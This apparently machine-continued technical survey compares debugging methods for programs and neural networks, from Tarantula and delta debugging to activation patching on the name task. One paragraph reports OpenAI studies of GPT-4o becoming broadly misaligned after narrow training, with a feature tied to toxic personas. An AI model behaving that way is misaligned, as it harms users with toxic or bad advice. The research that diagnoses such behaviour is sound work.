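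A maximal formula can still do worse than another formula on particular defects. COINSE's *Human competitiveness of GP* (2017), a post by Yoo's research group, reports a further proof that no formula is at least as good as all the others for every defect and program. Which maximal formula is most useful depends on which kinds of defect are common, and we need data to find that out.

The formula may also matter less than the program it is applied to. Steimann and colleagues inserted up to 600 defects, one at a time, into each of ten Java programs and ranked the programs' methods with Tarantula, a modified Tarantula and Ochiai. They counted how many correct methods a programmer would inspect before reaching the defective one. Ochiai and the modified Tarantula did much better than the original Tarantula, but the count varied more between programs than between formulas.

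### Why a high score is not a cause

Lines 1, 2 and 12 of the median function run in every test, so they have the same counts and score. No additional test could separate them, because any input that runs one runs all three. If the defect were in line 1, that line would score 0.5, the same as the two correct lines, however many tests failed. Early evaluations placed the defective line last in such a tie. According to Steimann and colleagues, later ones assume a random order, which puts the defective line at position (n + 1)/2 on average among n tied lines. In this example, its average position would be second of the three and fifth overall.

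Control flow can also make scores misleading. Suppose a program has 100 tests, and 20 of them enter a block of code that contains a defect. Ten of the 20 fail, and all the other tests pass. Later in the block, an `if` statement runs a harmless logging line in 10 of these 20 tests, and five of those 10 fail. So 50% of the tests that run the logging line fail, compared with under 6% of the tests that don't. Tarantula gives both the logging line and the defect a score of 0.9. The logging line gets this high score because it runs only inside the block with the defect.

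This is confounding, since entering the block makes both the logging line and the failure more likely. In 2010 Baah, Podgurski and Harrold proposed correcting for it with a method from statistics. For each line, they fit a regression across all the tests:

failure = α + τ × (line executed) + β × (controlling test executed) + error

The controlling test is the condition that determines whether the line runs, such as the `if` before the logging line. With this term in the equation, τ compares runs that reached the same condition and then took different branches. For the logging line, these are the 20 runs that entered the block. The failure rate is one half both for those that log and for those that don't, so τ is 0. The defect has a τ of 0.5 because half the runs that enter the block fail and none of the others do.

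In the median function, τ is 0.5 for line 6, 0.33 for line 5 and 0.25 for line 3. The order is the same as before, and the two correct lines, 5 and 3, still have positive scores. The regression estimates the effect of executing a line, not whether the line is wrong. Running line 5 helps cause the failure, because the function cannot reach line 6 without it. The regression cannot estimate the effect of lines 1, 2 and 12, because every test runs them.

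The estimate is causal only if nothing else affects both whether the line runs and whether the test fails. An unusual input might send the program down a rare branch and also trigger a defect somewhere else. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold later adjusted for data dependences as well, which removes some but not all of these cases.

An experiment can test a line more directly. *DeepFL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes mutation-based fault localization, which makes a small change to one line, such as replacing `<` with `>`, and reruns the tests. One such method, MUSE, scores a change by the fraction of failing tests it fixes, minus a weighted fraction of passing tests it breaks. Changing line 6 of the median function to `m = x` fixes t6 and breaks nothing. Reversing the comparison in line 5 breaks t1 and t5 and fixes nothing, so line 5 gets a negative score even though all three spectrum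 formulas rank it high.

DeepFL is a neural network that finds bugs in ordinary programs by combining more than 200 measurements of each part of the code. Li and colleagues found that the mutation-based measurements contributed most. These take more computation than a spectrum, because each mutation requires rerunning tests, while a spectrum needs each test to run only once. Some lines also have no suitable mutation.

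### When does a neuron count as active?

A spectrum for a network uses neurons in place of lines of code and misclassified inputs in place of failing tests. Since nearly every neuron runs on every input, it also needs a threshold above which a neuron counts as active.

The choice can change the scores a lot. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on three images the network gets wrong, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on four it gets right.

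| Threshold | Active on errors | Active on correct answers | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

The network is the same at all three thresholds, but at 0.8 the neuron has the highest possible Tarantula score and its lowest Ochiai score.

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) was the first paper to apply these formulas to neurons. For every neuron in the hidden layers (those between input and output), the tool records a hit spectrum, which is the same four counts with "active" in place of "executed". It builds a separate spectrum for each class of image, because images of one class tend to activate similar neurons. It then selects the k most suspicious neurons, preferring later layers when scores tie.

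Eniser and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that training left the neuron's weights poorly adjusted. To test this, they modified images that the network had classified correctly:

1. For each selected neuron, compute the gradient of its output with respect to every pixel. This shows which small changes to the image would make the neuron more active.
2. Average the gradients over the selected neurons.
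3. Change the pixels in the direction of the average, by at most 10% of their range.
4. Give the new image to the network and see whether it still answers correctly.

They did this for three small networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and three that classify CIFAR-10 images, and compared the selected neurons with random ones. On the first MNIST network, with ten neurons selected, accuracy on the modified images fell to 23% for Tarantula and DStar and 20% for Ochiai. It was 75% with ten random neurons.

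The CIFAR-10 results were less consistent. On the first CIFAR-10 network, again with ten neurons, accuracy was 20% for Tarantula and 16% for Ochiai. It was 90% for DStar, which was less effective at fooling the network than random selection (79%). Across the CIFAR-10 networks, DStar did not differ significantly from random selection. Ochiai's advantage over random selection was statistically significant on every network, but it was very small with ten neurons on the third CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy was 88% for Ochiai and 91% for random selection.

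Spectrum scores can pick out neurons that are useful for constructing misleading images, at least with the right formula. The experiment doesn't establish whether these neurons caused the original errors, because it changes the image, which affects every neuron, rather than changing a neuron while leaving the rest of the network alone. Eniser and colleagues noticed that the modified images often raised the activity of suspicious neurons they had not selected.

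The test also doesn't use the original misclassified images. Suppose a network mistakes some 4s for 9s because their tops are nearly closed. A neuron that detects closed loops will be more active on these images than on other 4s, so it will look suspicious. Altering a clear 4 to activate the neuron more strongly may well change the network's answer to 9. But the neuron is detecting loops correctly, and the fault may be in how later layers weigh its output. A more direct check would be to set the neuron to a typical value on the misclassified images and see whether the network then classifies them correctly.

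### Scoring pathways

A single neuron may reveal little about how an error spread through the layers. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) therefore presents NP-SBFL, a method that looks for sequences of suspicious neurons. The method starts with a step similar to slicing, dividing the output score among the neurons in the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. It then divides each neuron's share the same way, layer by layer, back to the input. In each layer it keeps the smallest set of neurons that together account for a chosen fraction of the total (70% in the paper's experiments).

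Only these neurons enter the spectrum for that image. The networks use rectifiers, so zero is the natural threshold, which avoids the arbitrary cutoff in DeepFault. The method takes the k most suspicious neurons in each layer and treats them as a faulty pathway. But it scores each neuron separately, so the chosen neurons may not pass much information to each other.

Hashemifar and colleagues again tested the selection by modifying correctly classified images. Raising the activation of a neuron in a late layer can lower activations in an early layer, so they worked through the layers in order, trying to keep the earlier neurons active as they raised the activations of later ones. They report a fault detection rate of 96.75% with Tarantula, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai.

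The name is misleading. The rate is the share of misclassified modified images that activated the chosen pathway, averaged over six networks and three values of k. The same average for all the modified images, including those the network still classified correctly, is 96.9%. Activating the pathway therefore did not distinguish errors from correct answers, just as a line of code that runs in every test does not distinguish failing tests from passing ones in spectrum-based localization.

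The modified images fooled the networks more often than DeepFault's did. On the third CIFAR-10 network, with Tarantula and ten neurons, accuracy fell to 41%, while it stayed at 93% with DeepFault. On the digits, however, the new method altered the images about twice as much in total, which may explain part of its success there. Hashemifar and colleagues did not compare their pathways with random ones or alter any neuron inside the network, so it is unclear whether the pathways are faulty.

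### Ranking features by activity

Sparse autoencoder features are a better unit for a spectrum than ordinary neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features like those in an attribution graph. Most features are exactly zero on most inputs, so "active" and "inactive" have clearer meanings for them.

A researcher can skip the threshold altogether and rank features by their difference in average activity:

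difference = mean activation on behavior prompts − mean activation on contrast prompts

In 2025, OpenAI researchers used a similar ranking to study why GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in a narrow area. They compared each feature's activity before and after the training, so they were comparing two models rather than two sets of prompts. They then amplified or suppressed the top-ranked features one by one to see which ones changed the model's behavior. One feature they linked to toxic personas had an especially strong effect.

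The second step was necessary because a difference in activity shows only an association. In the name task, for example, a feature that detects repeated names will be much more active on the behavior prompts than on the contrast prompts. It would rank near the top even if no later component used it. A feature can also have a large difference in activity and a small effect, as in this invented example:

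| Feature | Difference in activity | Effect on logit difference per unit | Estimated total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The third column is a gradient, and multiplying it by the difference in activity gives an attribution score, which estimates the effect. Ranking by activity puts A first, but ranking by estimated effect puts B first by a factor of 20. A later OpenAI study of misaligned completions switched to attribution for this reason. It compares misaligned and acceptable completions from a single model to find the features that contributed to the difference, so it does not need a second model.

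Attribution relies on an estimate, but it accounts for what happens after a feature becomes active. A spectrum contains no information about that, no matter how many prompts it covers.

### Creating the runs at random

Confounding arises because the researcher does not control which parts are active. Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks Using Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*, avoid much of it by choosing the active parts at random. Their tool, PROTOZOA, scores the pixels of an image rather than components of the network. It makes 2,000 copies of the image, masks a different random set of pixels in each, and records whether the network gives each copy the same label as the original.

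The first copy of the image has a fifth of its pixels masked. If the label stays the same, the next copy has more pixels masked, and if it changes, the next copy has fewer, which keeps a mix of both outcomes. Each pixel then has four counts, which are the numbers of copies where it is visible or masked and the label is the same or different. The usual formulas rank the pixels by how strongly their visibility is associated with the original label.

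In the median function, any run that reaches line 6 has already reached line 5. Masked pixels are not linked in this way, because the tool picks them independently of what the image shows. If the network tends to stop giving the original label when a certain pixel is masked, masking that pixel is probably part of the reason. This is closer to a randomized trial than to ordinary debugging, where programmers cannot freely choose which lines each test runs. The conclusion applies only to masking, though, and an image full of blank pixels may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

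Finally, PROTOZOA builds an explanation by masking every pixel, then restoring pixels in order of rank until the network gives the original label again. For most images, about 10% of the pixels are enough.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct explanations to compare theirs with, so they used two substitute measures, both on the image classifier MobileNet. The first was the size of the explanation, on the view that a smaller set of pixels captures the decision more precisely. The second was how many images they could get the network to misclassify by blacking out the highest-ranked pixels, up to 10% of the image. PROTOZOA did better on both than SHAP, a widely used method that assigns each pixel an importance based on game theory. PROTOZOA had an advantage because it kept the best of four formulas for each image, but most of the formulas also beat SHAP individually.

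Both substitutes involve changing the input and checking the output, so they give better evidence of causation than a score alone. They show that the chosen pixels matter to the label, but not which neurons use them or how.

The explanation may also be larger than necessary. PROTOZOA only adds pixels, so a pixel it restored early may no longer be needed by the time the label returns. Sun and colleagues think this is unlikely with a good ranking, but the tool doesn't test this by removing pixels.

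## Delta debugging: narrowing the difference between two runs

Delta debugging consists largely of removing things to see whether the effect remains, a step that PROTOZOA leaves out. It starts with a passing run, a failing run, and a list of the differences between them. It then runs the program many times with only some of the differences present, and discards those that are not needed to produce the failure.

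*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) introduced delta debugging with a real case. A new release of GDB, a widely used debugger, had stopped working with Zeller's graphical front end. The new release differed from the old one in 178,000 lines. A programmer can quickly find a single bad change by applying half of the changes, testing the result, and continuing to halve. But two changes may cause a failure only in combination, and if they are in different halves, neither half fails. Half of the changes may also fail to compile without the other half.

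### Splitting, testing and splitting again

Hildebrandt and Zeller, in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (2000), deal with both problems by varying the size of the parts. Their algorithm, `ddmin`, starts with n = 2:

1. Split the current set of changes into n parts of about equal size.
2. Test each part on its own. If one fails, keep only that part and start again with n = 2.
3. If no part fails, test each complement, which is the current set without one of the parts. If a complement fails, discard the missing part and continue with n − 1 parts.
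4. If no complement fails either, double n and go back to step 1.
5. Stop when every part is a single change and step 3 finds nothing to discard.

A failing test is progress because a smaller set still produces the failure. Doubling n makes the complements larger, and a large complement is likely to fail too because it is so close to the original failing set. However, each failing test then removes less, so progress is slower.

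In Hildebrandt and Zeller's example there are eight changes, and the program fails only if changes 1, 7 and 8 are all present:

| Current set | Parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1–4, 5–8 | Neither half fails, so split into four |
| 1–8 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | Fails without 3–4, so discard them |
| 1, 2, 5–8 | 1–2, 5–6, 7–8 | Fails without 5–6, so discard them |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 1–2, 7–8 | Neither half fails, so split into four |
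| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | Fails without 2, so discard it |
| 1, 7, 8 | 1, 7, 8 | Needs all three, so stop |

They count 19 tests, two of which repeat earlier ones. Testing every subset would have taken 256.

The result is 1-minimal, because the last round removed each remaining change by itself and the failure never recurred. A smaller set may still exist. Suppose the changes are the characters of an input file, and two of them are a pair of brackets that the failure doesn't need. Removing either bracket alone gives a syntax error, so `ddmin` keeps both, even though the failure would still occur with both removed. ORBS tries deleting two or three adjacent lines at once for the same reason. Ruling out every smaller set would require testing all the subsets of the result, and their number doubles with each additional change.

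The changes can be almost anything that a program can run with or without. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) applied `ddmin` to the executed statements of a short script that multiplies the numbers from 0 to 5. A dynamic slice of the product would contain every multiplication. The search discarded nearly all of them, since multiplying by 0 once makes the product 0.

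### Tests without an answer

A test can pass, fail in the way under investigation, or be unresolved, for example because the program crashes somewhere else or doesn't compile. `ddmin` can discard something only when a test fails in this way, and a search with many unresolved tests is slow.

GDB was a hard case because its 178,000 changed lines formed 8,721 separate edits, and almost any mixture of old and new code was unusable. Cleve and Zeller report that nearly all the tests were unresolved until the mixtures came close to either the old release or the new one. The search found the single responsible edit in 470 tests. Keeping edits to the same file or directory together reduced this to 289 tests, and grouping edits by function reduced it to 97.

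The user also has to decide which failures count as the same. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller fed random characters to `troff`, a typesetting program, until it crashed. The search reduced one 10,000-character input to 3 characters that still caused a crash. But when the test counted only crashes at the original place in the code, the search had to keep 393 characters. The three-character input had evidently triggered a different bug.

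Zeller's first algorithm always finds a truly minimal set if three assumptions hold. `ddmin` reaches a 1-minimal set without them, but they affect how fast it does so and what the result means.

Monotony means that once a set of changes causes the failure, adding more changes never makes the test pass. Zeller describes a hypothetical program that fails when an HTML tag has no matching closing tag. In the input `<A></A><B>`, the failure comes from `<B>`. If the search first tests `<A>` alone, the program fails and the search stops there, even though `<A>` didn't cause the original failure because `</A>` closed it.

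Unambiguity means that the failure does not have two independent causes. The Mozilla browser crashed when it printed a page of 896 lines, and `ddmin` took 57 tests to reduce the page to one line with a `<SELECT>` tag. The page contained several such tags, any of which may have been enough to cause the crash. The search returns only one cause, so Zeller suggests fixing it and searching again if the failure persists.

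Consistency means that every combination of changes gives a definite pass or fail. The GDB edits violated this assumption in almost every test.

### Isolating one difference

`ddmin` simplifies a failing input, while a second version of the algorithm, `dd`, isolates a difference. It maintains two sets of changes, one that passes and a larger one that fails. A failing test shrinks the larger set and a passing test expands the smaller one, so both outcomes bring the sets closer together. The algorithm stops when adding any one of the remaining changes to the passing set, or removing it from the failing set, would alter that set's outcome. It returns the remaining difference between the two sets.

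A crash in an old version of the C compiler GCC shows how this works. The compiler crashed on a short function containing this line:

```
z[i] = z[i] * (z[0] + 1.0);
```

Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, used an empty file for the passing run. The changes were the function's tokens, such as names, numbers and operators. The compiler accepted the function's header alone and the header with the variables initialized, but crashed once the `for` loop was included. The search continued inside the loop and ended with the difference "+1.0", because removing only the plus sign or only the number gave a syntax error. The whole search took 21 tests and about two seconds.

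"+1.0" is a cause of the crash, but not the only one. Zeller had earlier run `dd` on a longer file containing the same function, treating each character as a separate change. That search took 59 tests and isolated the `i =` in `i = i + j + 1` instead. Removing either piece of code prevents the crash, and which one the search returns depends on how the user divides the input.

An isolated difference can also be uninformative without its context. The Unix program `ul` crashed on any input of 516 or more printable characters. `ddmin` had to keep 516 of them, and needed between 2,307 and 7,138 tests to check that it could not drop any. `dd` needed at most 22 tests to isolate one character. Adding that character to the other 515 or so caused the crash, but almost any other character would have done the same. The crash was due to the length of the input, which is visible only in the part that both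 runs share.

The number of tests depends mainly on how many are unresolved. If every test passes or fails and there is one cause, `dd` is a binary search and needs about log₂ k tests for k differences. Cleve and Zeller give 2s log k as the best case for isolating s causes. In the worst case, both algorithms need k² + 3k tests. First, every test is unresolved until the parts are single changes, which takes

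2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2k, or about 4k tests

Then each round discards only one change, and only after testing everything else:

2(k − 1) + 2(k − 2) + … + 2 = k² − k tests

For 100 differences, the total is 10,300 tests, compared with about 7 for a binary search.

### Copying values from one run into another

Knowing that adding 1.0 triggers the crash doesn't explain what goes wrong inside GCC, so Zeller applied the search to the compiler's internal state. A debugger stops the passing and failing runs at the same point and lists the values that differ. The search copies some of the failing run's values into the passing run, lets it continue, and checks whether it now crashes. Activation patching similarly copies activations from one run of a network into another and checks whether the output changes.

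Copying a memory address from one run to the other can fail because the address may point to something unrelated there. In GCC, copying such an address caused an immediate crash. Zeller's tool, HOWCOME, therefore represents each run's state as a graph, with values as nodes and relations such as "points to" as edges. It matches the two graphs and treats each unmatched node as something to insert or delete. If one run has an extra item in a list, for example, HOWCOME identifies that item as the difference, rather than every address that changed because of it.

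HOWCOME compared a run that crashed with one whose input lacked only "+1.0", at three points:

| Point in the run | Differing values | Tests | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the compiler | 1 | 0 | The name of the input file |
| `combine_instructions` | 871 | 44 | An extra node for "+" in the compiler's tree |
| 95th call of `if_then_else_cond` | 1,224 | 15 | A pointer that makes the tree loop back on itself |

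The first test copied 436 of the 871 values, and GCC stopped with an error about inconsistent state. Copying the other half did no better. GCC began to compile normally again only when the search tried smaller groups, which let the search rule out values. Even so, the search took 44 tests, which is much closer to the best case of about 20 than to the worst case of more than 760,000.

The three results form a cause-effect chain. The addition in the file gave the compiler's tree an extra node, which later led to a cycle in the tree, and a function that followed the cycle never finished. Zeller ran 12 such searches on five programs, and each ended with a single difference.

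Surprisingly, a program can still run after the search overwrites some of its variables with values from another run. Zeller explains that these values at least come from a consistent state, so a small group of them has a fair chance of fitting into the other run. The rest of the program also acts as a filter, because if a mixture causes something that happened in neither original run, the test is unresolved and the search tries another group. A neural network produces a full set of logits from any mixture of activations, so it has no such filter unless a researcher adds one.

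The method can only find values that exist in both runs and differ between them, and the value it finds may be correct. HOWCOME cannot distinguish a correct difference, such as the extra node for "+", from an error, such as the cycle in the tree. Zeller therefore had to judge which states were wrong, and then ran further searches between the last correct state and the first wrong one. These searches led to code that rewrites (a + b) × c as a × c + b × c. The code used the same copy of c in both places, which created the cycle.

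### Finding the moment when the cause changes

Cleve and Zeller (2005) tried to locate the defect without asking a programmer to judge the states. They looked for cause transitions, moments when the cause of the failure shifts from one variable to another. The code that runs at such a moment creates the new cause, so it is a plausible place for the defect.

In `sample`, the sorting program that prints 0 11 when given 11 14, the cause is `argc` at first. Just after the call to `shell_sort`, it is `a[2]`, the stray 0. Later it is the temporary variable `v`, and finally `a[0]`, which the program prints. The algorithm first isolates the cause near the beginning and the end of the run. If the two differ, it isolates the cause at a point halfway between them, and repeats this in each half where the cause changes. Finding m transitions in a run of n steps takes about m log n delta debugging searches.

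One of the three transitions in `sample` is at the defective call, and the other two are inside the sorting routine, which is correct. In GCC, the algorithm found nine transitions. The last was at the harmless statement `return x`, one dependence away from the defect. The algorithm could not identify the defect itself because only the failing run executed that code, so there was no passing state to compare with. The diagnosis took about 12 hours, mostly because the debugger was slow.

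For a broader test, Cleve and Zeller used the Siemens programs, a standard collection of seven small C programs with 132 variants, each containing one inserted defect. They could use 129 of the variants. They imagined a programmer who starts at the reported locations and follows dependences outward until reaching the defect, and measured how much of the program the programmer would have to read. The best earlier method, nearest neighbor, picks the passing run whose executed code is most similar to the failing run's and reports the differences.

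| Method | Points directly to the defect | Defect found within 10% of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 0% | 16.5% |
| Cause transitions | 4.7% | 26.4% |
| Cause transitions, skipping irrelevant code | 5.4% | 35.7% |

Cleve and Zeller's claim to do twice as well as earlier methods rests on the last row, where the programmer also uses dependences to skip code that could not have affected the reported transitions. Without that help, the improvement is 60%. In nearly half of the runs, the programmer would still have to read at least 40% of the program. The measure assumes that the programmer recognizes the defect on sight, which makes every method in the table look better than it would in practice.

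### Behavior that neither run had

The choice of passing run can mislead the search before it copies anything. Sumner and Zhang, in *Algorithms for Automatically Computing the Causal Paths of Failures* (2009), give an example in which a program sets `x = a + 4` instead of `x = a`. It fails when `a` is 2 and `b` is 3, and passes when `a` is 2 and `b` is 1. Because `x` has the same wrong value in both runs, the search cannot find the error. Instead it traces the failure to `b`, a correct input, which explains why the runs differ but not what is wrong with the program.

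They prefer to compare the failing run with an altered version of itself, so that both runs have the same input. Their tool reverses the outcome of one `if` or loop test at a time until the program gives the right output, which worked for 8 of 12 real bugs. They also match up the two runs more carefully, because comparing the first pass through a loop in one run with the second pass in the other can make a harmless counter look like a cause.

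A more basic objection concerns the mixed state itself. Sumner and Zhang, in *Comparative Causality* (2013), show the problem with a program like this one:

```
1  y = int(input())
2  z = int(input())
3  if y > 1 and z < 6:
4      y = 5
5  else:
6      y = y + 1
7  print(y)
```

Given 1 and 3, it prints 2. Given 2 and 6, it prints 3. Suppose that 3 is the wrong output, and that the search copies values just before line 3:

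| Values at line 3 | y | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing run | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Failing run | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Passing run with the failing y | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Passing run with the failing z | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Copying y alone makes the test on line 3 true, although it was false in both runs, and the program prints 5. It prints 3 only if we copy both y and z, so these two form the smallest set that reproduces the failure. Sumner and Zhang argue that z should not be in the set, because the outputs of the two runs differ only because line 6 added 1 to different values of y. They call this problem confounding from partial state replacement.

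Whether z caused the failure depends on the question. If z had been 3 in the failing run, the program would not have printed 3, so z did matter by the ordinary test of causation. But the program would have printed 5 rather than the correct 2, so z does not explain why one run gave 2 and the other 3. An isolating search would return y alone, provided that it treats an output of 5 as unresolved. It would first copy z into the passing run, where it changes nothing, and then add y. Both sets would then include z, so the difference between them would not show its influence.

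Sumner and Zhang tested state copying on 15 real bugs in programs such as `tar`, `grep` and `make`, and confounding damaged the results for 11 of them. In one, `tar` tries to create a directory that already exists. The call returns −1, and a separate variable, `errno`, records the reason. When the search copied only the −1 into the passing run, `errno` did not match, so `tar` treated the error as unrecoverable and quit. The −1 was an essential step in the real failure, but the search could not confirm this.

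State copying also misses causes that work by preventing something. Sumner and Zhang found this in five of the 15 bugs. A program modeled on their example shows how it happens:

```
1  p = int(input())
2  q = int(input())
3  if p < 3:
4      q -= 3
5  if p > q:
6      p = 3
7  print(p)
```

The passing run starts with 5 and 3 and prints 3. The failing run starts with 1 and 9 and prints 1, because it skips line 6. At line 5, p is 5 and q is 3 in the passing run, while p is 1 and q is 6 in the failing run. Copying p = 1 into the passing run is enough to make it print 1, so the search stops there. But copying p = 5 into the failing run does not repair it, because 5 is less than 6, so the test is still false and the program prints 5. Printing the correct 3 also requires copying q = 3 from the passing run.

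### Dual slicing and tests in both directions

Sumner and Zhang first limit which values the search can copy. They do this with dual slicing, which traces dependences backward from the differing output in both runs at once. It follows a dependence only if the value or test outcome differs between the runs, or if the statement ran in only one of them. In the program with y and z, the trace goes from the printed y to line 6 and then to the input of y. It skips the test on line 3, which was false both times, so it never reaches z. In the second program, the test on line 5 had different outcomes, so the trace follows it to both p and q. The trace also includes line 6, because dual slicing covers the passing run as well.

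The dual slice may still contain values unnecessary to the explanation, so delta debugging reduces it further. Each candidate set must now pass two tests. First, copying its values from the failing run into the passing run must produce the failing output. Second, copying its values from the passing run into the failing run must produce the passing output. In the second program, p alone passes only the first test, while p and q together pass both.

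Finally, after the values are changed, the program runs with restrictions on which branches it can take. If both original runs took the same branch at a test, the altered run must take it too. If they took different branches, the program evaluates the test normally. If only one original run reached the test, the altered run takes the same branch as that run. Under these rules, when y = 2 is copied into the first program, the test on line 3 stays false and the program prints 3.

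On the 15 bugs, the new method needed an average of 125 reruns and about 2.6 minutes per explanation, compared with 1,109 reruns and nearly 14 minutes for state copying. It captured the root cause of 11 bugs, while state copying captured 4. For the four bugs that the new method missed, the passing run was too different from the failing one to be informative. The new method's explanations averaged 35 executed statements, compared with 330 in the dual slices alone. Sumner and Zhang checked by hand which statements belonged in each explanation, using their own definition of a good explanation.

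Because of the restrictions, the method explains the difference between two particular runs and does not predict what the program would do if someone really changed y. When y is 2 and z is 3, the first program normally prints 5, but the method makes it print 3. The explanation of the difference may be more useful for debugging. A person who wants to know how the program responds to a change needs the unrestricted run.

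None of this helps if the failure depends on a large part of the state. Zeller warned in 2002 that delta debugging may then run many tests only to find that it cannot narrow the difference, and gave numerical and cryptographic programs as typical examples. In a small example from the 1999 paper, the failure requires all eight changes, and the search takes 14 tests to return the same eight. A network's forward pass is also a numerical program, so a search over its components may have the same problem.

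## Activation patching and its gradient estimates

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of a network into another. Testing every component this way requires a separate run for each, so researchers who work with large models often use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each one.

### Three runs on the name task

Take "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the behavior prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, make the contrast prompt by changing only the repeated name. It then ends "Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer is "John". The experiment has three steps:

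1. Run the behavior prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run the contrast prompt and record the logit difference, still computed as "Mary" minus "John".
3. Run the contrast prompt again with one component's output replaced by its saved value. Later components compute as usual from whatever they now receive.

Repeating step 3 for each component gives each one a score. The contrast prompt is also an ordinary sentence from the name task, so if the logit difference averages 3.56 on behavior prompts, it should average about −3.56 on contrast prompts. If restoring one head raises it to −1.78, that head has recovered 1.78 of the 7.12 difference between the two runs, a normalized effect of 0.25.

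This direction is denoising. Noising goes the other way, putting a contrast value into the behavior run. Write Y(b) and Y(c) for the logit difference on the behavior and contrast prompts, and Y(b; M←c) for the behavior run with component M set to its contrast value. Then:

noising effect = Y(b) − Y(b; M←c)

denoising effect = Y(c; M←b) − Y(c)

Dividing either one by Y(b) − Y(c) normalizes it. Noising tests whether M's value is necessary for the behavior, and denoising tests whether that value is enough to restore the behavior.

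The two tests can give different results for the same component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component C that reads from A and B. All three are on for the behavior prompt and off for the contrast prompt.

| Circuit | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A and B | C turns off | C stays off |
| C = A or B | C stays on | C turns on |

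Noising misses A in the "or" circuit, and denoising misses it in the "and" circuit. Sumner and Zhang required a set of program values to pass both tests. In each circuit, A alone fails one test, while A and B together pass both.

Denoising can also make a late component seem solely responsible for the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's saved value recovers the answer, because that value already reflects the head's output. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words.

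### What changes when the program is a network

Zeller's tool had to match up the memory of two runs before it could copy anything between them. Every run of a network has the same components, so head 9.9 in one run corresponds to head 9.9 in the other. But activations also belong to token positions. If one prompt has a longer name, every later position shifts, and a patch would put the activation for "gave" where the one for "a" should go. Researchers therefore write prompts from templates, which rules out the many behaviors that don't fit one. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the template requirement by labeling spans of text with their role, such as "subject", and combining the scores within each span, so that "War" and "Black Plague" can count as the same position. The paper also uses language models to write and apply the labels.

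A patched network never crashes, so every patch gives a number. Researchers therefore avoid the unresolved tests that slowed Zeller's search of the GDB changes, but they also get no error message when the mixture of activations is meaningless.

The result of a patch is also graded. A head that accounts for a tenth of the behavior gets a score of a tenth, so one pass over the components ranks them all, and a researcher can see partial effects before finding a complete cause. But the result depends on how the output is measured. For example, head 11.10 lowers the model's score for the right name. Zhang and Nanda detected it with the logit difference but missed it with the probability of the right name. That probability averaged only 0.03 on the contrast prompts and can't go below zero, so no head could reduce the average by more than 0.03.

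### Mediation analysis rather than debugging

Interpretability researchers seem to have developed this experiment without drawing on the debugging literature. They usually trace it to causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. For example, a training course might raise wages through both the skills it teaches and the certificate it awards. An analyst might ask how much wages would rise if only the skills changed. In a network, the prompt is the cause and the patched component is one route.

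Zhang and Nanda call patching a variant of mediation analysis, and Wang and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues with bringing the method to language models. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) equates the result of a patch with the "indirect effect" of Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001), and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) places patching within Pearl's theory of causality. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) equate noising with the natural indirect effect from mediation analysis, and denoising with the pure indirect effect from the same field. They also draw on the theory of actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) cite work on patching, statistics and active learning, but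 nothing on debugging.

Researchers have applied delta debugging to the inputs of neural networks. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) uses it to shrink the code given to models that analyze programs. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to cut down the examples in a prompt, and mentions Zeller's cause-effect chains as a development of the algorithm. Neither paper uses it to search the network's internal state, which would most closely match Zeller's later work. The two fields therefore encountered some of the same problems independently. Sumner and Zhang were already testing state changes in both directions in 2013.

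### Patching one edge at a time

Replacing a head's output changes what every later component reads. If the logit difference falls, the head may have written to the output directly, or it may have influenced a later head that did. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to distinguish these cases. To test the direct path from a head to some receiving component, they:

1. Run both prompts and save the activations.
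2. Run the behavior prompt with the head set to its contrast value and all other heads held at their behavior values, and record what the receiver would now read. The MLP layers recompute, so the path may pass through them.
3. Run the behavior prompt once more, giving the receiver this altered input and letting everything after it compute normally.

This search found the Name Mover Heads when the logits were the receiver. Wang and colleagues then asked what controls where those heads attend. They chose the heads' queries as the next receiver because the values seemed only to copy names and the keys came from an early word that carries little information about the task. Four heads, the S-Inhibition Heads, had a large effect through the queries.

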